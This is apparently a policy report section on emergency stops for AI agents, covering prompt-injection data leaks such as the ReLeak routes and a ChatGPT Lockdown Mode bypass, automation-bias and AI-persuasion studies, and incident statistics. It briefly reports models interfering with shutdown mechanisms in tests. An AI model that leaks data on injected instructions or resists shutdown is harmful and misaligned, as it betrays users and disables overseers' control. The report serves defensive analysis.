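A stop can still prevent later leaks when it comes too late for the first. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 400 employees, and each employee's assistant leaks one message the next time the employee uses it. If a monitor catches the first leak at 9:10 and the company suspends the assistant for everyone at 9:20, most of the 400 may not have used it yet. A control that ended only the first employee's session would leave the others exposed.

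### Narrower access and blocked channels

These limits support the view that companies should focus on preventing leaks, because an emergency stop can only try to contain a leak after it has started. Willison argues that people who combine tools from different suppliers can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta. He lists leaks in more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the path the data left through.

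He is much less confident in products marketed as recognising malicious instructions. He says a filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security. If an attacker sends 20 different emails and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

Continuing the illustrative example, the table gives the number of records exposed at 200 a minute under different combinations of controls.

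| What the agent can reach | Leak found after a day | Agent stopped after 21 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 records | 288,000 | 4,200 |
| 50,000 records | 50,000 | 4,200 |
| 2,000 records | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Any number, with every outbound channel blocked | 0 | 0 |

Limiting the agent to 2,000 records protects more people than the stop does, even if nobody notices the leak for a day. This limit also works if the agent sends everything in one request, in which case the right-hand column would be as bad as the left. At this speed, the stop helps only if the agent can reach more than 4,200 records. Blocking every outbound channel is better still, as long as the block works.

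But blocks have failed. Microsoft's documentation said the environment where Copilot runs code couldn't send traffic out, but one of the ReLeak routes sent traffic out from it. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode is designed to limit such leaks. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) explains that it restricts some outbound connections and turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, live links to other services and file downloads. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers found a way around it, which OpenAI has since closed.

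A block also protects only users who turn it on. Sophos, another security company, notes that the agent program OpenClaw can run its tools inside isolated containers, but only if the user enables this. According to OpenClaw's own documentation, the isolation is "not a perfect security boundary".

Narrow access makes an agent less useful, because an assistant can't answer questions about a company's email without reading it. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the AI security firm Zenity, doubts that narrow access can work on its own. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of "Whac-a-Mole" and recommends detecting exposure and "reacting fast". Zenity sells agent security, so this advice suits its business, but he has a point about large organisations, where permissions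 accumulate over years and agents can search everything those permissions allow without getting tired.

His examples include leaks that need no outbound channel. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to see. But old sharing links and overly broad groups can give an employee permission to open a restructuring plan she would never have found on her own. If she asks Copilot about her goals for the year and it retrieves the plan, a confidential document has reached the wrong person. The agent has still kept to its sources, shown the answer only to her, and met all of Gartner's conditions for an observe agent.

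A stop wouldn't help with that first answer, because she would have read it before anyone could react. The proper fix is to correct the document's permissions. If the same mistake affects many documents and the company needs a week to correct them all, a stop is useful because the company can suspend the assistant in the meantime. A stop could have helped in a similar way when Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential, despite Microsoft's data protection policies. Microsoft says it has fixed that fault.

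The same reasoning applies to a flaw that the vendor hasn't patched yet. Cato had reported all three ReLeak routes by 20 August, but Microsoft didn't close the last one until 15 November, at least 87 days after learning of it. Suspending the affected feature would have protected customers in the meantime, but they would have lost something they were paying for. Customers couldn't make that choice themselves because they didn't know about the flaw.

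A company needs both prevention and an emergency stop when an agent has to combine a large store of private data with untrusted content and an outbound channel. A common example is an assistant that reads a sales team's email and researches customers on the web. Limiting the assistant's access to data reduces how much it could leak, and restricting its web requests makes a leak less likely, but neither restriction can be complete without making the assistant useless. If a leak still happens and takes more than a few minutes, then of these measures, only halting the agent can still protect the records that have not yet leaked.

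The case for a stop is much weaker if an agent can open only one small file, has no outbound channel and shows its answer to someone who was already allowed to read the file. The company would do better to test whether that agent's outbound channels really are closed.

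## Can an agent that only advises do harm, and would a stop help?

An agent that can't send data out can still do harm through the person who reads its answers. Suppose an advise agent at a benefits office wrongly tells an officer that a family no longer qualifies, and she ends their payments. The agent had no write access, and the payment records show only that she made the change. An observe agent can lead her to the same mistake with a summary that leaves out the family's second child.

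### How advice becomes action

One way an agent that only advises can do harm is through anchoring, where the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose a claims handler would have valued a damaged car at £4,000, but first sees the agent's figure of £2,500. She thinks it's low and settles on £3,000. She has reviewed and changed the output, as Gartner's advise level expects, but the customer still loses £1,000.

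Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alert. The second error is harder to catch. If an agent wrongly flags a claim as suspicious, a fraud investigator can check it, but she may never open a claim that the agent failed to flag.

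Time pressure limits how much people can check. Ten officers who handle 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day have 4.8 minutes per case. If a proper check takes ten minutes, even conscientious officers can't check every case properly.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it appeared to make the errors from wrong advice larger. The evidence for larger errors is only suggestive because it comes from descriptive statistics alone.

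Approval fatigue builds up over months. If an agent is right 95% of the time, an officer sees 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so careful checking nearly always finds no error. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) mentions approval fatigue only for act-with-approval agents and gives no data on it. But a clerk who pastes an advise agent's drafts into her own emails is also approving them, and can get just as tired of reading them.

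### Following wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. In the third of its four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then received AI advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time for some students and the wrong answer every time for others. It then argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question for everyone, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average.

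Half the students learned the right answer after each question. The table shows how many of those who discussed the questions with the AI gave up a correct answer to the fifth question.

| AI's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did not do significantly worse than one that had been right (the gap was between 38% and 48%). Students' trust also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

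On the fifth question, 42% of students who could discuss the answer with the AI switched answers, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. An agent that explains itself at length may therefore be harder to resist than software that displays a score.

These rates probably overstate what an ordinary workplace agent would achieve, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could and let it invent facts. The students also had little to lose by being wrong. The finding about feedback is more useful here, because many workplaces provide none. A recruiter who rejects a good applicant on an agent's advice will probably never find out how well the applicant would have done.

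*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

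The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the other three cases, and the gap on those cases would have been about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors would do better without it.

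Experience helps people resist wrong advice, though studies disagree about how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

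In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, trainee radiologists chose the right next step 84.0% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy dropped among early-stage trainees but not advanced ones. Dratsch's very experienced readers did become less accurate, perhaps because the run of ten correct suggestions had led them to trust the AI. Jones and colleagues' students also deferred most often to an adviser with a perfect record. People may therefore be less likely to catch a more accurate agent's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

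### West Point cadets resist

People don't always follow advice. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep or change their own. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries.

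In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it had been tested made little difference to the matched public.

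The cadets' military and AI training may explain their caution, but the study can't establish that because the cadets volunteered from a single course and the public answered in 2022, three years earlier and mostly before ChatGPT. Resistance also had a downside, since about 45% of the easier AI rounds in both groups counted as rejections of correct advice.

All of these percentages are uncertain because of how the study counted rounds. Its totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the recommendation. If so, the 45% is too high, because people who already agreed with correct advice had nothing to reject. The 8.3% and 18.2% would understate how often people gave way when the AI contradicted them, because people who had already made the AI's mistake had no correct answer to give up.

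### Persuasion on purpose

An advise agent can also argue for whatever its operator wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

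The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Volume seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is a problem for a firm that relies on its staff to spot an agent's errors, because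 a longer answer contains more to check and may also be more convincing.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up found no remaining effect on donations. But a temporary change in attitude can still have lasting consequences, because a donor who later loses interest in a charity doesn't get the money back. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and £1 is a small sum, so the results may not carry over to a doctor advising a patient she knows or to a large investment.

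### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme shows how long bad calculations can keep producing bad decisions. It used ordinary data-matching software, with no language model. From 2016, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

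Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if she was working while on benefits, so she seems to owe money even though she reported everything correctly.

Compliance officers had generally treated a mismatch as a lead to investigate, often by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt used much the same arithmetic, but a figure that had been advice to an official now became a debt unless the recipient disproved it, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. With officials taken out of most cases, notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

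Officials could have suspended the scheme at any time, so they didn't need a faster off switch. In 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt, but the government continued the scheme without appealing. It didn't stop raising debts on averages alone until 19 November 2019, when a court challenge by a former student, Deanna Amato, was about to be heard. Eight days later, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that her debt had no valid basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later called it "neither fair nor legal".

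Law and institutions had been the obstacle. *The Law of Stop* finds the same for most economic and societal harms from AI that a stop could have limited. Halting the scheme didn't return anyone's money. In May 2020, six months after the halt, the government announced that it would repay A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

### When advice counts as a decision

European law has two tests that could prevent an organisation from describing a system as advisory when its output effectively decides the outcome. The first comes from a December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision.

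The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could lack legal protection, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

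How people use the output therefore matters more than the software's permissions. If one bank refuses almost everyone with a score below a certain number, and another treats the same score as a minor factor, the score may be a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. An administrator could estimate which it is by counting how often staff depart from the score. The judgment gives people a way to have individual decisions reviewed, but it doesn't require an emergency stop. A data protection authority can separately order a company to stop processing the data.

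The second test is Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. It releases a system from the high-risk category, even if its use is on the Act's list, when it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
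- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

None of this exempts a system that profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates their characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work. The recruitment agency's ranking agent therefore stays high-risk, but an agent that only converted CVs to a standard layout could probably go without a stop.

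A weakness of Article 6(3) is that the provider makes the assessment itself and may not know how customers will use the output. For example, a job interview summary may influence the outcome more than the applicant's own answers if the recruiter reads only the summary, even though writing it can look like a preparatory task.

### A chatbot that would have had to stop talking

California's unenacted PAUSE bill, AB 1988, would have required companion chatbots, whose only output is conversation, to stop talking to users who repeatedly showed signs of crisis. Because the trigger was the user's condition, the bill would have applied whether or not the chatbot could access files or accounts. But if the stop waits for repeated signs, harmful replies can reach the user first. Silence can also be dangerous for someone who is alone at night, so a safe stop would need a person or a crisis line to take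 over from the chatbot.

### How many decisions a stop can save

A benefits office provides an illustrative case. Its advise agent makes recommendations on 1,000 cases a day, of which 5% are wrong, and officers follow 60% of the wrong ones. The office discovers the fault after 20 working days:

decisions to reopen = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 20 = 600

Halting the agent at that point prevents another 30 wrong decisions each day but doesn't help the 600 families who have already received one. As with leaks, detecting the fault earlier helps far more than stopping the agent faster. If the office had found the fault after five days, it would have had 150 decisions to reopen, while an extra hour's delay in halting the agent adds only about four.

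The office also has to find the 600 wrong decisions among the 20,000 cases. They look like the right ones, so if the office kept no copy of the advice, it has to review every case. At ten minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours, or 42 working days for all ten officers, who can't handle new cases in the meantime.

Keeping copies of the advice might not shorten the review much by itself. If the officers followed every correct recommendation and rejected 400 wrong ones, the other 19,600 of the 20,000 decisions match the agent's advice and still need review. Copies help far more if they reveal a pattern. If the agent went wrong only with self-employed applicants, and they make up a tenth of the caseload, the office has to review only about 2,000 cases.

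Before the review, the office has to recall any bad recommendations still in the officers' queues, or officers can keep making wrong decisions based on them the next morning. After a successful review, the office can pay the missing benefits, but a family that lost its flat in the second week may not get it back.

### Is the person the stop?

Many companies would say the person who decides is already the emergency stop for an agent that only advises. This argument is good when that person has time to check, knows the subject, and can see evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For example, a clerk who notices that a customer paid last week can delete the draft reminder faster than any administrator could halt the software.

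The experiments suggest that such a person is a partial safeguard. The table below replaces the assumed 60% in the benefits example with some of their results. The experimental tasks have little in common with benefits decisions, so the totals only indicate how widely the protection a person provides can vary.

| How often people follow wrong advice | Decisions to reopen after 20 days |
|---|---|
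| 67% (students, adviser with a good record, feedback; Jones and colleagues) | 670 |
| 48% (students, adviser with a bad record, no feedback; Jones and colleagues) | 480 |
| 21% (students, adviser with a bad record, feedback; Jones and colleagues) | 210 |
| 18.2% (young members of the public; Kahn and colleagues) | 182 |
| 8.3% (West Point cadets; Kahn and colleagues) | 83 |

Even officers as sceptical as the cadets would make 83 wrong decisions. They might also reject much correct advice, which would harm other applicants and make the agent less useful to the office.

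Training and procedure can improve these odds, but neither guarantees much. The cadets were trained and resisted wrong advice, but the doctors still lost 14 points after 20 hours of training. An office could also require officers to record their own view before they see the agent's. People did this in the cadet and tumour studies, where wrong advice changed relatively few answers. But the students in Jones and colleagues' study also recorded their answers first, and the AI still persuaded many of them to abandon what they knew.

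A person who rejects advice also protects only the case she is handling. In the benefits example, officers rejected 20 wrong recommendations a day, or 400 before anyone discovered the fault. Each rejection prevented a wrong decision for one family, while the agent kept advising the other nine officers. If the office had counted and examined the rejections at the end of the first day, it might have stopped the agent with 30 decisions to reopen instead of 600.

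## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and does autonomy matter?

The benefits office is an invented case, but for *The Law of Stop*, Perez also studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. In about 80% of the incidents he kept for analysis, nothing interrupted the system.

### How Perez coded the incidents

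The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that wouldn't have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 copy, which holds 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, and set aside 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400. Both read the same summary and up to eight reports on each incident, and neither saw the other's answers.

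The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. Removing the 187 where it was not left 1,213. The models also recorded what, if anything, stopped the system, whether a stop would have been feasible, what kind of harm occurred and how autonomous the system was. When their answers about a stop differed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed in advance. If no rule settled it, he generally chose the answer that was worse for his own argument, so a doubtful stop counted as a stop.

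The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two coders who nearly always answered "no stop" would often agree by luck. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.46, which implies that luck alone would have produced about 63% agreement:

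(0.80 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

The models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, and changed five. His figures on what stopped a system are therefore more reliable than those on what could have stopped it.

### Who stopped the systems

Of the 1,213 incidents, 241 had a stop and 972 (80%) did not. The share without a stop would have risen to about 86% if Perez had resolved the doubtful cases the other way.

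| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Perez concludes that harmful AI is usually stopped by institutions and rarely by switches. But an institution still needs a way to carry out its decision. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was producing racist messages. Perez codes this as a private decision, though someone at Microsoft must have had a control that worked. His last category counts cut-offs that fire inside the system in real time, which are closer to circuit breakers than to emergency stops. The table therefore mostly shows who or what made the decision,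 and the 13% doesn't measure how often a switch was useful.

It is also hard to tell what counts as a stop. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. He codes no stop for a Californian shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a small child. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. He also lists robodebt as a court-ordered stop, although the government had stopped raising such debts before the court order.

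Many of the 972 harms were probably over before anyone could have reacted. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but he counted a stop as possible even if it needed technology that nobody had built at the time. By that standard, even a leak that takes a single web request could have been stopped.

### Stops by degree of autonomy

Perez sorts systems into agentic, assistive and non-agentic groups. Agentic systems pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with limited supervision. Assistive systems help a person make a decision, and the non-agentic group includes tools that just return an output. His rules put a patrolling robot in the agentic group but exclude automatic emergency braking, because it only reacts to a momentary condition.

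| Autonomy | Incidents | Share with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 17.6% |
| Assistive | 210 | 22.9% |
| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% |

The odds of a stop were about 2.2 times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Adjusting for the type of harm raised the ratio to about 3.1, because agentic incidents more often involved physical harm, and incidents with physical harm tended to lead to a stop less often at a given level of autonomy.

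Perez can't tell whether people are quicker to halt autonomous machines because they distrust them or because the machines are more dangerous. Licensing may also explain part of the difference, since no agency issues permits for most chatbots. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, used an existing power when it suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, in 2021.

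The agentic group also contains few AI agents of the kind a company might connect to its mailbox. Of its 120 incidents, 81 involved physical harm. Perez gives the type of machine for 30 agentic cases in which the technology to stop it was missing. Of these, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The 31.7% may therefore be a better guide to cars than to software that sends invoices.

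Autonomy was also among the classifications on which the two models agreed least. Perez decided the cases where they differed himself and reports the result with caution. But stops also rose with autonomy among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, so his rulings didn't create the pattern.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez divides the 972 incidents without a stop into three groups. In the first, someone could have stopped the system, using a switch or a legal power, but didn't. In the second, the technical means to stop it existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the third, the technical means was missing. The counts in the first column below follow from his published figures.

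| Autonomy | Available stop not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was authority in 87% of non-agentic cases, 58% of assistive cases and 14% of agentic cases, and technology in the rest. The agentic figure is based on only 35 incidents.

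A law that only required companies to build a stop switch would have supplied what was missing in at most 126 of the 972 unstopped incidents (13%). The share is 10% for non-agentic systems, 15% for assistive ones and 37% for agentic ones. Such a law would therefore help more with agentic systems, but even most of their incidents went unstopped for some other reason.

Even 13% is probably too high. Perez's examples of missing technology are the mall robot and a Tesla whose Autopilot drove it under a lorry in 2016, killing the driver. The Tesla already had brakes, but both machines lacked a way to recognise the danger in time. Another stop button wouldn't have fixed that failure of detection, which is the first part of stop latency.

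COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is Perez's main example of missing authority. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing for years while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Much like an advise agent, it only gave judges a number and changed no records. Its critics needed an institution with the job of reviewing the program and the power to suspend it. They didn't need an off switch, because a court could have ignored the score.

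COMPAS may not belong in the second group, since the courts that heard the challenges could have halted its use. The two models' labels often differed on this boundary. They differed for 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule applied, Perez put the incident in the first group. Moving a case between those groups doesn't affect the argument about switches, because neither group lacked the technology.

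Assistive systems are the closest match to Gartner's advise level. In 103 (64%) of the assistive incidents without a stop, someone could have acted. A firm that relies on its staff to stop a system that gives bad advice should therefore decide in advance who will do it and on what evidence.

Of the 51 cases of physical harm in which the technology to stop the system was missing, 18 involved chatbots or similar programs. Most of these 18 concerned self-harm or medical advice.

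### The rule about deepfakes

The figures for missing authority depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez treats harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), as a legal gap, because the main problems for victims are that platforms have no duty to remove the content and that no remedy works across borders. But he also notes in his rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical problem.

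*The Law of Stop* tests this by counting as technical the 78 gaps that the rule classed as legal when the models disagreed. That would lower the legal share of the 632 gaps from 80% to 68%. The test is too mild, because the models also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share would drop to 41%, and missing technology would become the more common problem.

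Most of these incidents presumably involved image, audio or text generators, which are non-agentic. The 87% for non-agentic systems is therefore the least reliable of the three percentages. This rule affects the 14% for agentic systems less, because most of that group's harms are physical.

A duty to build a switch would do little for deepfake victims under either coding, because the copies would stay online.

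### Stops in products now on sale

The incident database contains little information about the office agents that companies can buy today. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 prominent products as they stood on 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them.

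Four others can run autonomously but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. HubSpot's agents reach level 5 on the Knight Institute's scale when an event, such as a change in the data, starts them automatically. At that level, an emergency off-switch is supposed to be the user's only control.

Staufer and colleagues read public documents and tried some demonstrations, but they didn't test whether the stops worked. A company may have a stop it hasn't described, or may describe one that fails. The researchers gave the 30 developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments.

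A documented stop can also affect more than the task the user wants to end. On some business platforms, the only choice is to halt every agent or withdraw the deployed one. If the accounts office used such a platform, its manager might have to halt every other department's agents to end one run of reminders, and she might well hesitate. With two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, the user can't easily intervene after sending a request until the agent has finished.

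Someone also has to notice that a stop is needed. Twelve of the 30 products either had no documented usage monitoring or only told users when they reached their limit. Ten showed a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, which gives an attentive user a better chance of spotting a mistake.

Staufer and colleagues included only products with write access, so their study doesn't show whether read-only agents have stops. Claude Code provides limited evidence on this question. It starts read-only and asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and the user can stop it at any time, so at least in that product, the same control covers both reading and writing.

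### Can organisations halt the AI they use?

A vendor's stop button is of little use if nobody at the customer's office knows how to use it. ISACA (2026), an international association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 56% didn't know. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 32% thought it would take them up to an hour and 7% thought longer.

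Confidence in stopping AI quickly seems to be more common than a tested process for doing so. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. If the same people answered the question about how quickly they could stop it, at least 20% of all respondents expected to do so within an hour without such a process.

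A fast agent can also do a lot of harm in an hour. At the earlier leak's rate of 200 records a minute, 12,000 records would leak while the company halted the agent, in addition to those leaked before anyone noticed. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 21% of the 681 European respondents could halt a system within half an hour, and 59% didn't know how quickly they could.

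An auditor who answers "don't know" may simply never have asked how long a shutdown takes, even if an engineer in the same organisation could do it in a minute. ISACA also awards professional certifications, so it has some interest in showing that organisations are unprepared, although it doesn't sell a stop mechanism.

A survey by Kiteworks, a software company, addresses agents more directly. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of the survey's 459 security and compliance respondents lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, so this number deserves more caution than ISACA's. ITPro also says the gap is widening, but it compares the 79% with Kiteworks' own forecast of 60%, which shows only that the forecast was too low.

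None of the published survey results separate read-only agents from autonomous ones, so they would not show whether a company had rehearsed a shutdown for the agent that pays suppliers but never considered one for the agent that searches its files.

### Is the harm where the stops are?

Non-agentic systems account for 73% of Perez's 1,213 reported incidents, assistive systems for 17% and agentic systems for 10%. The share of incidents with a stop is highest among agentic systems, but a rule that required stops only for those systems would have covered 120 of the incidents.

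This doesn't mean that a non-agentic system is more dangerous than an agentic one, because nobody knows how many of each were in use. There were 883 non-agentic incidents and 120 agentic ones:

883 ÷ 120 ≈ 7.4

If people used more than about seven non-agentic systems for every agentic one, the agentic systems had more reported incidents per system. At 100 to one, their rate would be nearly 14 times as high. A ratio that high seems plausible, since the incidents go back to 2003 and software agents have become common only recently.

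Uneven reporting also distorts the counts. A fake video of a politician is public, but a read-only agent may leak a customer list without leaving any trace a journalist could find. A firm that stops an agent before it does damage has nothing to report, so the database probably misses many successful stops. The May 2026 copy of the database also predates the Hugging Face break-in.

"Non-agentic" also doesn't mean "read-only". The non-agentic group includes image generators with no access to a company's files, and automatic brakes that physically slow a car. An agent that searches a personnel database for an hour takes many steps but changes nothing, so it could fall into any of the three groups, depending on how the coder understood "acting on the world". Perez didn't record permissions, so there is no incident rate for read-only agents to compare with the rate for agents that can write.

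A company therefore can't use these counts to show that its read-only agents are safe enough to go without a stop. The incident reports include AI systems with limited autonomy, and fewer than one in five of those that caused harm had a stop.

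## What must a stop cut off at each tier, and what does stopping cost?

Perez's incident data records whether something stopped a system, but stopping an agent can mean cutting off several things separately. After ending the invoice agent's process, the office manager may still have to cancel its keys, empty its outbox and find any work it has passed to other programs. The agent's tier largely determines how much must be cut off.

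### Six places to halt an agent

Someone can halt an agent at any of six points: the model, the tool interfaces, the agent's server, the model's servers, the hardware and the power. *The Law of Stop* describes stops ranging from revoking an agent's identity and permissions to enforcing the stop in the computing hardware. The table applies the six points to the invoice agent, assuming its controlling software runs on the firm's server and its model in a developer's data centre.

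| Halting point | Who can use it | Effect | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | The agent gets no more answers from that model | The agent, if its software switches to a backup model |
| Tool interfaces | The firm, or whoever runs the tool | The mail server and ledger reject the agent's requests | The agent, using any tool nobody has blocked |
| Agent's server | The firm | The controlling software ends | Work already passed to other servers |
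| Model's servers | The developer or its cloud provider | The machines that produce the answers stop | Copies of the model in other data centres |
| Hardware | The owner of the chips, if they have an off-switch | The chips stop computing | The same work on other chips |
| Power | The data centre's operator | Everything in the building stops | The same service from another building |

The firm can stop an agent at the agent's server or at the interfaces to the firm's own tools without anyone else's help, and stops there do the least damage to others. Cutting off a data centre's power to prevent some payment reminders would be wildly disproportionate, but it might be the only option left if an agent had taken over the software that manages the servers.

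Stopping an agent at one point may not be enough, because work it started can continue without it. Suppose the invoice agent has given a bulk email service a list of 300 reminders to send over the morning. Ending the agent's process doesn't stop the emails, because the service can send them without the agent. Someone has to cancel the job at the email service, which belongs to another company.

Perez argues that the law should require a way to stop an agentic system at each site where it can be halted, along with an emergency public power over the infrastructure. He also wants backup channels for when a stop fails. Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, which is a good reason to keep all these controls where the agent can't tamper with them.

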